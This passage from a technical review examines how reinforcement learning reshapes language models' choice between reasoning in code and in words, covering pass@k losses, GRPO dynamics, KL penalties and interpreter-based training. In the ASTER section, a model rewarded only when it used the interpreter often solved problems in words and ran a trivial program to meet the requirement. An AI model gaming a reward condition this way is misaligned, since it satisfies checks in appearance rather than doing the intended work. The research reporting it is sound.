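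To track it, they sampled four answers from the base model for each training question and measured how later updates changed their probabilities. The changes grew larger as training went on, and the correct answers became less probable. This isn't necessarily harmful, since a model can replace one correct solution with another. But between pairs of checkpoints, stronger negative interference was associated with a larger drop in pass@128, which suggests that the model was losing some solutions without replacing them.

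GRPO's clipping term did little to prevent this. The share of changes beyond the clipping limit stayed stable for answers in the current batch but kept growing for the sampled answers outside that batch.

On-policy sampling and interference together produce what Nguyen and colleagues call winner-take-all learning. Questions that the model already answers well supply most of the useful updates, and the habits that work on those questions spread to the rest. Nguyen and colleagues take the idea from *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), which predates RLVR. A learner whose behaviour determines its training data can end up learning one thing at a time, even where learning several at once would be better.

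### What the models lost

On Minerva, the trained models were more likely to solve a question on one attempt, but the two Qwen models were less likely to solve it in 256 attempts:

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | pass@1 | 16.82% | 23.96% | 23.14% |
| | pass@256 | 70.67% | 65.07% | 68.75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | pass@1 | 11.60% | 29.40% | 30.42% |
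| | pass@256 | 66.91% | 60.66% | 71.70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | pass@1 | 8.25% | 15.81% | 17.0% |
| | pass@256 | 49.26% | 50.73% | 57.35% |

SELF, in the last column, is a remedy that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

They attribute the decline on Minerva to the loss of code. The Llama model offers some support for this, since Shao and colleagues found that it never wrote code on MATH-500, and its pass@256 on Minerva did not fall. But the sample is small, and the two Qwen models differ from the Llama model in many ways besides their use of code.

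Losing code also can't be the only reason that models lose solutions. On AIME 2025, the Llama model's chance of solving a question within a large number of attempts fell from 48.22% to 25.28%, though it presumably used almost no code to begin with. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chance of solving a MATH-500 question within 256 attempts fell from 96.0% to 92.8%, even though reasoning in words had worked better than code on that benchmark from the start. But on AIME 2024, the same model became more likely to solve a question within many attempts. This training often seems to narrow a model's reasoning, and the loss of code is one example.

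The higher pass@1 on Minerva also shows that the models' single answers were correct more often, even as they used their better style less. The change was worthwhile for someone who takes only one answer from the model, even though it left the models unable to solve some questions.

### Training on the questions a model gets wrong

SELF changes GRPO in two ways. First, it skips a question during training if the model's most probable answer is correct, which stops easy questions from supplying most of the updates. Second, it adds a penalty for making the base model's answers improbable.

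This second change reverses the usual KL penalty, which averages over the answers of the model in training. Suppose a base model writes code 65% of the time and training reduces this to 0.1% without changing the answers within each style. The usual penalty is then about 1.04, and it would rise only to about 1.05 if code disappeared completely, because answers the trained model never writes don't count toward the average. The reversed penalty averages over the base model's answers, most of which are in code. It is about 3.84 and grows without limit as the share of code approaches zero.

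Both Qwen models kept more of their range on Minerva with SELF than with GRPO, and the 7B model did better than it had before training. On MATH-500, SELF raised the 7B model's pass@256 to 97.80%, while its pass@1 of 79.82% was only slightly below GRPO's 80.36%. Producing the extra answer takes time, but skipping questions saves about the same amount.

These results support the idea that easy questions crowd out other solutions, but they don't separate the effect of the choice of questions from that of the reversed penalty. The weight on the penalty was only 0.0001, so the choice of questions may have mattered more. Nguyen and colleagues also report that SELF preserved more varied predictions of the next token, but they don't count how often the model still used code, and it could have kept a wider range of solutions in words.

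### Were words better from the start?

Nguyen and colleagues found that, before training, the Qwen2.5-Math models were more accurate on MATH-500 in words than in code. Shao and colleagues found the reverse, by a wide margin, for the same models on the same questions. In the two-style model, training should favor whichever style is more accurate, so the two findings imply shifts in opposite directions.

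Nguyen and colleagues give each question equal weight when averaging accuracy within a style, while Shao and colleagues give more weight to the questions on which the model chose that style. This difference cannot explain all of the disagreement, because it doesn't affect overall accuracy, and the two teams' figures for that differ too. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 58.83% overall in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 36.2% in Shao and colleagues' tests. Shao and colleagues measured 52.6% for this model in code and 17.2% in words. No weighted average of those two figures can exceed 52.6%, so the model must have performed better within at least one style in Nguyen and colleagues' tests.

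The prompts are one likely reason. Both teams used the model's standard instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but Nguyen and colleagues also repeated it in slightly different words after the question. Small changes like this can greatly affect accuracy. When Shao and colleagues moved the standard instruction to after the question and put a generic greeting-like line in its place, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 63.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* warns that this sensitivity makes baseline scores from different papers hard to compare.

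With the standard prompt, Shao and colleagues could extract a final answer from only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 500 responses, which left about 105 without one. The model answered 175 questions in words and got 49 right. In the extreme case where all 105 unreadable answers were in words, it got 49 of the other 70 right, or 70%, compared with 60.9% in code. The real figure is probably lower, but unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain much of why the model seemed to do worse in words.

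The sampling temperature may have added to the problem. Shao and colleagues tested at temperature 0, which tends to make language models get stuck in loops, and the Qwen2.5-Math models were more prone to loop when reasoning in words than in code. Nguyen and colleagues tested at 0.6, which adds some randomness and makes loops less likely. Both teams trained at a temperature of 1, so neither team's test scores exactly measure the accuracies that drove the training.

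If unfinished answers were the main problem, the two studies would be fairly consistent. In Shao and colleagues' set-up, code would have had an early advantage because it helped the model reach a readable answer. As the model learned to finish its answers in words, code would have lost that advantage and the model would have used it less. In Nguyen and colleagues' set-up, words would have had the advantage from the start. This would also explain why the questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B first answered in words were fairly easy for it later.

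MATH-500 may also distort the comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct 54.60% of the test, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen many of these problems in pretraining. If it had memorized solutions to some of them in a particular style, its accuracy in that style would partly measure memorization, and the prompt could affect which solutions it reproduced.

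## Why did small models settle on code and larger ones on words?

Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen2.5-Math, so outside researchers can only guess how much code it contained and how good that code was. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public datasets, then applying reinforcement learning. The small models usually ended up answering in code. The larger ones moved to words if their pretraining data included a large set of solutions in words.

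### Three sets of worked solutions

Nearly all the pretraining mixtures contained two collections of mathematical documents. Zhao and colleagues added as many as three sets of questions with solutions written by other language models, sometimes repeating a set several times.

| Dataset | Solutions | Form | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python function | GPT-3.5 |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Program between special tags, then a boxed answer | Mixtral-8x7B |
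| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Natural language, then a boxed answer | Llama 3.1 405B |

All three datasets draw on the training questions of GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and the two OpenMathInstruct datasets also draw on MATH. Zhao and colleagues could tell which dataset an answer resembled because every TinyGSM solution defines a function with the same name and every OpenMathInstruct1 solution uses the same tags. They counted any answer without either marker as words.

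They then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K's training questions, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked the format and accuracy of the models' answers to the test questions.

### The grader runs the programs

In one TinyGSM problem, Benjamin wants to buy oranges at $0.75 each, has $18, and is $9 short. The solution is a program that adds 18 and 9, divides by 0.75, and returns the result. The answer, 36, doesn't appear in the code, so Zhao and colleagues ran the program to grade it.

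The program runs but its result never goes back to the model, so this is neither code reasoning nor tool-integrated reasoning. Zhao and colleagues mention running the code only for evaluation, but the training reward must have depended on it too, since a TinyGSM answer contains no number to check. On GSM8K they also graded OpenMathInstruct1 answers by running the program, so an answer could count as correct even if the model then stated the wrong number.

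Code has an advantage because the interpreter does the arithmetic. A model that answers in words has to work out 27 ÷ 0.75 itself, while a model that writes TinyGSM code only has to set up the division. This may partly explain why the small models moved to code. The larger models moved to words even though they then had to do the arithmetic themselves.

### One format takes over

The 150M model with all three datasets in its pretraining mixture came to write only TinyGSM code in less than one epoch (one pass through the training questions). Accuracy rose most during this change. The model's most common answer among 64 attempts also became correct about 5% more often, but pass@64, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, fell slightly towards the end of training.

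PPO also improved accuracy without a change of format in a model pretrained only on TinyGSM. The model's programs became more uniform, even in details that don't affect the result, such as the kind of quotation marks around a comment. Repeating TinyGSM up to eight times in the pretraining data raised both the final accuracy and the gain from PPO.

### Cases that starting accuracy and frequency don't explain

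Most of the small models ended up with TinyGSM code, which was usually their most accurate format before PPO. But several runs are harder to explain:

| Model | Datasets in the mixture | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM code |
| 150M | TinyGSM, 8 × OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, TinyGSM more accurate | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
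| 1B | TinyGSM, 4 × OpenMathInstruct1 | Not stated | OpenMathInstruct1 code |
| 1B | TinyGSM, OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM more accurate | Words |
| 1B | All three | Words rarest, TinyGSM most accurate | Words |

The paper is inconsistent about the 1B model trained without OpenMathInstruct2. The appendix text describes a move to natural language, but the caption for that run reports OpenMathInstruct1 code. The caption is more plausible because the training mixture lacked the main source of solutions in words.

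In the first run, a format with a 28% share displaced one with 62%, so the most common format doesn't always win. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, give a useful way to see how this can happen under GRPO, which produced the same outcome as PPO here. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers to a question are correct, and some feature appears in $k^+$ of the correct answers and $k^-$ of the wrong ones. The update changes the feature in proportion to

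$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose a model gives 16 answers. Ten use the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and 3 of those are correct. Four use TinyGSM, and 3 of those are correct. The other two use words, and both are wrong. TinyGSM makes up 3 of the 6 correct answers and 1 of the 10 wrong ones, a difference in share of +0.4. OpenMathInstruct1 makes up 3 of the 6 correct answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones, a difference of −0.2. TinyGSM gains, even though it is rarer than OpenMathInstruct1, because it is more common among the correct answers than among the wrong ones.

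The same reasoning predicts the wrong result for the second run, which used eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 instead of four. The starting shares were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model switched almost entirely to the less accurate format. Its overall accuracy fell during the switch and again near the end. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode.

In theory, following the exact gradient of the average reward in small enough steps cannot lower that reward on the training questions. The drop must therefore have come from something the simple formulas leave out, such as noisy estimates, overly large updates, or a difference between the training and test questions. PPO's second network can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO has no such network and still led to the same format and a collapse that the model did not recover from. Repeating the run with different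 random seeds would show whether the extra copies reliably change the outcome.

### Why words could overtake code in the larger model

The 1B model trained on all three datasets is the hardest case for any account based on starting conditions, because words began with both a smaller share and a lower accuracy than TinyGSM code. The two-style model extends easily to three formats. If format $k$ has probability $p_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the average reward is $J$, then words ($w$) gain or lose ground against TinyGSM ($t$) at the rate

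$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_w}{p_t}=p_w(a_w-J)-p_t(a_t-J)$$

TinyGSM was the most accurate format, so $a_t$ was above the average $J$. Since words were rarer and less accurate, the right-hand side is negative, and words should have become even less common relative to TinyGSM. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly treats reasoning as selecting a pattern, which has its own success rate, and then generating an answer. If those success rates never changed, words could not have caught up.

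But training also changes how accurate each format is. Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 55% with code and from 40% to 70% with words. Code is more accurate for the first 40% of training, and words are more accurate after that. The model can then move to words if it still uses them often enough for the reward to reinforce them. Words must also improve much more per answer than code does, because a rare format gets fewer updates.

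Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that the 1B model has more capacity to answer correctly in words, while the 150M model may depend on TinyGSM's simpler and more predictable code. This is a conjecture, since they did not separately measure how fast each model size can improve in each format.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Among models pretrained on the same amount of data, larger ones improved slightly faster under reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. But the amount of pretraining data had a stronger effect, and these models reasoned in chess moves, so the study can't show that size helps with words in particular.

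The 1B models' scores on MATH-500 also suggest that they learned more from the solutions in words. Before PPO, the model trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 scored 33.4%, while the one trained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 scored 8.6%. After PPO on GSM8K, they scored 43.6% and 12.6%. Both OpenMathInstruct sets include solutions to MATH-style questions, so unfamiliarity with such problems doesn't alone explain the difference.

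However, the datasets differ in more than format. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the solutions in words, and it is a much stronger model than Mixtral-8x7B, which wrote the OpenMathInstruct1 code. There were also far more solutions in words. The 1B model may have moved to OpenMathInstruct2 because the solutions in that dataset were better, whatever their form. A fair test would have one model write both a program and an explanation for each question, then train models of several sizes on equal numbers of each.

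The run without OpenMathInstruct2 also counts against the capacity explanation. On that mixture, the 150M model ended up with TinyGSM code and the 1B model with OpenMathInstruct1 code. Model size changed the outcome even though both final formats were code that a grader ran. An ability to reason in words therefore can't be the only reason the larger model moved away from TinyGSM.

The Qwen2.5-Math models that switched to words have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so their size fits the pattern. Code also offered them less advantage, since no interpreter was doing the arithmetic. But training on code may still have helped the larger model in Zhao and colleagues' study after it stopped writing code. The 1B model pretrained on both TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 scored higher on GSM8K after PPO than one pretrained on TinyGSM alone or one pretrained on OpenMathInstruct2 and another question set.

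### The KL penalty and the training algorithm

A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01, the 150M model trained on all three datasets still moved mostly to TinyGSM, but it kept some answers in words. Its pass@1 was about the same as with the lower weight, and its pass@64 stayed stable instead of falling. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those with a weight of 0.001.

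In principle, even a weak penalty should preserve both formats. If a model could reach the exact optimum of the penalised objective, its probabilities would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{v(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two correct answers earn the same reward $v$, so their relative probabilities would stay as they were in the base model. Wrong answers would nearly disappear, but correct answers in words would remain. The objective therefore doesn't require the model to settle on one format. The collapse comes from the path training takes and from the model's use of the same parameters for many answers.

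GRPO also led to a single format, but less steadily. The 150M model first seemed to be settling on words, then abruptly switched to TinyGSM code. Its accuracy dropped during the switch and later recovered. With GRPO, the model ended up writing only TinyGSM code even at the higher KL weight. Zhao and colleagues suspect this is because their GRPO implementation applied the KL penalty in the loss, while their PPO implementation applied it through the reward.

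The researchers also tried expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on the distinct correct answers. After three rounds, the 150M models had shifted only slightly towards TinyGSM and were less accurate than with PPO. A model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM reached almost 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% with expert iteration.

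Zhao and colleagues attribute the slow shift to restarting from the base model in every round. Discarding the wrong answers probably matters too. In the example with 16 answers, expert iteration would keep three correct answers in each code format and lose the evidence that OpenMathInstruct1 code failed far more often. Similarly, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that a related method that trains only on successful attempts copied invalid steps from those attempts, while GRPO kept such steps rare.

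### When a model keeps more than one method

Training on correct answers can leave a model with more than one method. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system by forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order, and by backward reasoning, which starts at the end and undoes them. Some problems asked for the result of the operations, which suits forward reasoning. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits backward reasoning.

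Before reinforcement learning, the model picked a method at random and was right about 80% of the time on short problems. GRPO then taught it to use each method where it worked best, and its accuracy on longer problems of both types rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60%, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the training problems the forward type, the share of forward reasoning rose to match.

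This result helps to explain why Zhao and colleagues' models collapsed onto one format. GSM8K questions are all fairly similar, so one format could be best for nearly all of them. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained on two easily recognised types of problem, each with a different best method. A model can evidently learn to switch methods if the training questions reward it. Qwen2.5-Math may have given up code on Minerva, where code had been more accurate, because its training questions did not reward code enough.

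The questions can also determine whether a model finds a good method at all. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a simple network that has to find the end of a chain of links. Several methods can earn nearly the full reward, including a wasteful one that repeatedly moves backwards. The researchers proved that the network learns to follow the chain efficiently, step by step, if enough of the training examples need only a few steps. Without such examples, it learns almost nothing.

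In larger models, reinforcement learning may remove less variety than the steps before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model removed 7% of the variety in the meaning of its answers, while supervised training on reasoning from two other models removed 62%. These are averages over 15 tasks, including summaries and stories, so they could hide a complete change of format on mathematics problems.

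In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in a 1-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning on the base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After supervised training on worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that a model refines what it knows instead of exploring if it has already seen solutions to the training questions. Zhao and colleagues' models had seen such solutions in pretraining, which may be why their pass@64 fell.

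### How much pretraining has to supply

A model can't move to a format it never writes, but it may need only a little exposure to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with story settings instead of formats. They gave 100-million-parameter models arithmetic problems with the same structure but different settings, such as a zoo or a school. When a setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning didn't teach the model to solve problems in it. At 1%, the model learned to solve even problems with 20 operations, although it had seen only two-operation problems in that setting during pretraining.

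*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, using 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used fewer distinct methods, but some of them were absent from the base model's answers. The base model may still have been able to produce them, since 16 answers can easily miss a rare method.

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide stronger evidence of new methods because they controlled everything their model saw. They pretrained it to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct symbol. Reducing the hardest strings one rule at a time would have exceeded the limit on answer length. Before GRPO, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. During GRPO it learned to combine rules, for example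 by turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of first turning "ae" into "c" and then "bc" into "a". These combined steps became common only after thousands of updates, and whether they appeared depended on how pretraining had arranged the single steps.

Pretraining data can also matter more than model size. Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the 50 billion they had used to pretrain their 1B model. This substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH. A 4B model pretrained on the original data scored higher than the original 1B model but gained about as much from reinforcement learning. They didn't track the format of the answers, so it is unknown whether extra data could also make a small model settle on words.

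## Is code a worse medium for reasoning, or only when nothing runs it?

On algorithmic problems, language models do about equally well whether they reason in words or write a program and work out its result themselves. They do much better when an interpreter runs the program. Training can lead Qwen models to give up code when nothing runs it, but it has also led them to use more code when an interpreter was available.

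### What a program leaves the model to work out

A program states every step exactly, and its intermediate values have names, so later lines can refer to them without ambiguity. A loop can describe thousands of operations in two lines, which is convenient when a computer runs it, but a model without an interpreter still has to work out the result itself.

One problem from the 2026 AIME asks how many integers up to 100 equal a + b + ab for some distinct positive integers a and b. A short program can try all 4,851 pairs of different positive integers below 100 and print the number of distinct results that don't exceed 100. The correct output is 70, but writing the program doesn't bring the model any closer to that number. If the model writes the output directly below the program, it has to work out the count within a token or two.

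Algebra breaks the problem into much smaller steps. Since a + b + ab + 1 = (a + 1)(b + 1), a number n qualifies if n + 1 is the product of two different whole numbers greater than 1. There are 74 composite numbers from 2 to 101, and only 4, 9, 25 and 49 fail, because each is the square of a prime and can't be written as such a product. That leaves 70. The model can reread each step before writing the next, so it can detect a mistake or change its approach. An unexecuted program offers fewer such chances, because no results appear before the output, which the model also has to predict.

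The model could instead trace the program, writing down the value of each variable as it changes, but loops make this difficult. In the *CodeSense* (2025) benchmark, models had more trouble predicting values after a loop than predicting how many times the loop would run. Models also lose track of which pass through a loop they are on. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), models without special training in reasoning became 4 to 11 percentage points less accurate at following whole paths through a program when researchers removed the labels that numbered each pass.

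### Separating the notation from the execution

Comparing reasoning in words with running a program changes two things at once: the notation, and what does the computing. *PAL* (2022), an early method for answering questions with programs, already raised the question of whether Python or the interpreter deserved the credit. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, a study presented at ICML 2026, examined this on a larger scale by comparing three conditions:

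| Condition | What the model writes | What computes the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | An explanation without code | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program, then reasoning about what it does | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

The first two conditions differ in notation, but the model does the computing in both. The last two use the same program and differ only in what runs it.

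The researchers gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, three times each. The tasks included arithmetic, sorting, finding paths through networks, and optimisation. Executed code beat words by 31.6 percentage points, while simulated code beat words by 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61).

Tong and colleagues also split up the gap between executed and simulated code. Let $C$ mean that the program gives the right answer when run. Let $e_C$ be the chance that the model gets the wrong answer from such a program, and $r$ the chance that it gets the right answer despite a faulty one. Then

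$$\text{Acc}_{\text{executed}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{simulated}}=\Pr(C)\,e_C-\Pr(\neg C)\,r=0.3308-0.0161=0.3147$$

Since 48.84% of the programs were right, the models got the wrong answer from about two thirds of the correct programs. They got the right answer from only about 3% of the faulty ones. They could often write a program that solved the problem but could not execute it correctly themselves.

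To explain why the notation mattered so little, the study offers a simple mathematical model. It divides a piece of reasoning into a core $B$, which determines the answer, and surface details $U$, such as variable names or phrasing. A linear predictor $a^\top B+v^\top U$ then has the expected squared error

$$R(a,v)=R_{\text{core}}(a)+v^\top\Sigma_U\,v$$

where $\Sigma_U$ measures how much the surface details vary. The study assumes that words have all the surface variation of code and some more of their own, so $\Sigma_U$ is at least as large for words, and code can never do worse.

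This proof assumes that the extra variation in words carries no information about the answer. The AIME problem shows how that assumption could fail. Noticing that n + 1 has to factor makes the problem easy, but a program that tries every pair doesn't contain that idea.

In another test, the researchers translated programs into explanations and gave these to models along with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% with the question alone, 52.0% with a translated program, and 56.5% with reasoning originally written in words. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of explanation. But this model scored 4.5 to 13.3 points lower with the translations under every translation prompt, so translating may have lost something useful.

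### How far the 0.15 points can be generalised

The average combines small differences in both directions. GPT-4o-mini was 1.2 points less accurate with simulated code than with words, while Codestral, a model built for programming, was 0.8 points more accurate.

Also, 106 of the 1,113 problems were too hard to reveal a difference, since every condition scored zero on them. These included sorting problems, which a single Python command should be able to solve, so the zeros may be partly due to flawed prompts or grading.

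The researchers also tested two stronger models on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, so the interpreter gave it a smaller advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with simulated code than in words only when missing answers were excluded. It scored 73.4% on the 158 answers it gave with simulated code and 52.7% on the 330 it gave in words. If the missing answers count as wrong, the scores fall to 33.1% with simulated code and 49.7% in words.

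The experiment also differs from the mathematics tests on which Qwen models stopped writing code. In an algorithmic problem it is usually clear what to compute, and the hard part is computing it, whereas a competition problem often requires an idea before it is clear what to compute. In the simulated-code condition, the models also reasoned about the program in words before answering, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a guess at the output right after the program. The result therefore suggests that writing a program needn't hurt a model's reasoning, but it doesn't suggest that guessing the program's output works as well as reasoning in words.

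### Training with an interpreter

Using Tong and colleagues' accuracies, the two-style model gives a language model that uses code and words equally a slope towards code of about 0.0004 when it simulates the code itself and 0.079 when an interpreter runs the code. On such tasks, training would barely change the mix without an interpreter but would push the language model strongly towards code with one.

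Three studies trained Qwen models with a working interpreter: *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), which examines what it calls spontaneous code execution. In all three, the models came to use code in most of their answers.

| Study | Starting model | Answers with code | AIME 2024, trained with interpreter | AIME 2024, trained without |
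|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | From 40% to 80% in 100 steps | 43.3% | About 29% |
| *Agent RL Scaling Law* | Qwen2.5-7B | Fell at first, then rose to 89% | 50.0% | 13.3% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Rose to about 98% | 67.0% | 40.0% |

#### ToRL

ToRL gives the closest comparison with the earlier runs. Like Shao and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, Li and colleagues applied GRPO without a KL penalty to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. ToRL's software ran the first program in each answer and returned the output to the model, and training ignored the interpreter's tokens. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1, which has the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0 because GRPO rescales rewards within each group.

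The model ended up using less code in both of those earlier studies, which had no interpreter, but its use of code doubled in ToRL, which had one. In ToRL, the model also wrote a growing share of its code before its final answer, rather than afterwards as a check.

The interpreter wasn't the only difference, though. ToRL's prompt asks the model to combine natural language with programs, and the paper doesn't report how the use of code changed in its run without tools. The gain in accuracy is also somewhat uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and the model attempted each once, so 43.3% means 13 correct answers, and the 14-point advantage over training without tools comes from about four questions. The paper also gives the model's average over five tests as 62.1%, but the five scores it lists average 56.1%.

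#### Spontaneous code execution

The second study started with Qwen2.5-7B, the model that abandoned code most clearly in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The model received no worked examples of using the interpreter. At first it wrote less code, as it had without an interpreter, but then it began to write much more. *Agent RL Scaling Law* attributes the early decline to poor programs. This fits the two-style model, in which training discourages code until the language model's programs work better than its reasoning in words. In more than 90% of the correct answers that used code, Qwen ran only one program, even when it could have run several.

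The study also compared two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, both trained with PPO on the same questions. The first couldn't run programs during training, while the second could run up to 20 per answer. When tested, the first version hardly used code, although it could now run up to four programs. Its "code ratio" was 0.14, compared with 3.49 for the second version. This ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of answers.

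The run without an interpreter may have penalized code, so it may not be direct evidence that execution keeps a model using code. The study's written procedure ends an answer that tries to run a program beyond the limit, while the text describes a milder version in which the model is told it has no runs left and continues. Either version would discourage code more directly than ordinary training, which lets the model write a program and make up the output.

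The version trained with the interpreter scored much higher on AIME 2024 than the version trained without it (50.0% against 13.3%), but the two scored about the same on MATH-500 (80.2% and 80.6%). Shao and colleagues used MATH-500 to measure the decline of code, so the lack of benefit there suggests that a trained model can solve most of those problems just as well in words.

#### ReTool

Feng and colleagues first taught their model to use the interpreter. They replaced calculations in written solutions with programs and the programs' real outputs, and trained the model to imitate the result. They then applied PPO, rewarding only correct final answers.

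During this second stage, the model used code in more of its answers and earlier in each one. Its programs became almost five times as long, while its answers shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. The model reached 67.0% on AIME 2024 after 400 training steps, compared with 40.0% after 1,080 steps for a version that learned to reason only in words. Before any reinforcement learning, the model with the interpreter had already scored 40.9%.

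Because the model had just learned to write code by imitation, we can infer little from the later increase about whether it would have used code without that training. The increase does show that rewarding correct answers can make a model use code more often. Code use also rose in two similar studies. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), the share of answers with code rose from 86% to above 95% in one version of the training. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model's average number of successful program runs per answer on an arithmetic game rose from below one to about one.

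### When a model ignores the interpreter

Giving a model an interpreter doesn't guarantee that training will favour code. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which Alibaba had already trained to reason at length in words. When they gave the model an interpreter and rewarded correct answers, it ended up using the interpreter very little.

They then rewarded correct answers only if the model had also used the interpreter. The model used it more at first, but often fell back on solving the problem in words and running a trivial program to check the answer. They call this interaction collapse.

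The two-style model offers two possible reasons for the shift from code to words. The language model may write code too rarely for training to reinforce it much, or code may have had no advantage to reinforce. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) tested the same Qwen model on five mathematics competitions before any further training. It averaged 65.0% in words and 62.6% when the prompt told it to use Python. The difference is within the margin of error, and the results give no sign that the interpreter helped.

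Zhang, He and colleagues prevented the collapse by first training the model on solutions that ran many programs. The most useful set had only 4,000 solutions, each with at least nine runs. This kind of training initially lowered the model's score on AIME 2025 from 72.7% to 54.6%, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.0%, and to 90.0% when the model could write longer answers.

### Doing most of the reasoning in code

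Hwang and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to use words only for an initial plan, then write one program after another with only the interpreter's output between them. Their method, ThinC, starts with supervised training on 12,200 such solutions from a larger model and continues with GRPO.

The resulting model averaged 78.1% on the five competitions, while a Qwen3 model almost sixty times its size averaged 75.2% reasoning in words. This is a strong result for code, although the confidence intervals overlap and the 32,000-token limit on answers may have affected the two models differently. The ASTER model, which started from the same Qwen model but still reasons in words between programs, averaged 73.8%, so removing most of those words evidently did no harm and may have helped.

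ThinC also recovers well from mistakes. When the first three programs in an answer all failed to run, it still solved the problem at least 64% of the time. After five failed programs, it solved 33.3% of problems, compared with 18.5% for the ASTER model, which had solved 52.1% after one. The models failed on different problems, so the comparison is imperfect. But the figures suggest that the difficulty of noticing errors in code comes from not running it, since an interpreter reports when a program fails.

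Even this model reasons partly in English. On the AIME problem about a + b + ab, its plan begins by factoring the expression. Its first program outputs 70, and an English comment in the second explains why a loop can safely stop early. The prompt that produced its training examples called for reasoning in such comments. But the interpreter does the computing. In 99.2% of the model's solutions, the final answer appears in a program's output.

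Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, gave each of four ordinary models an interpreter and two examples of its own successful solutions, without changing its parameters. They compared these models with four related reasoning models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length in words. Over eight tasks, including logic puzzles, competition mathematics and correcting typos, the ordinary models averaged 66.5% and the reasoning models 61.9%. The ordinary model did better in three of the four pairs.

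The examples and the interpreter both mattered. DeepSeek V3 averaged 70.1% with both, but 50.1% when it had the examples but could reason only in words. With the interpreter and no examples, its score on an arithmetic puzzle fell from 22.1% to 12.6%.

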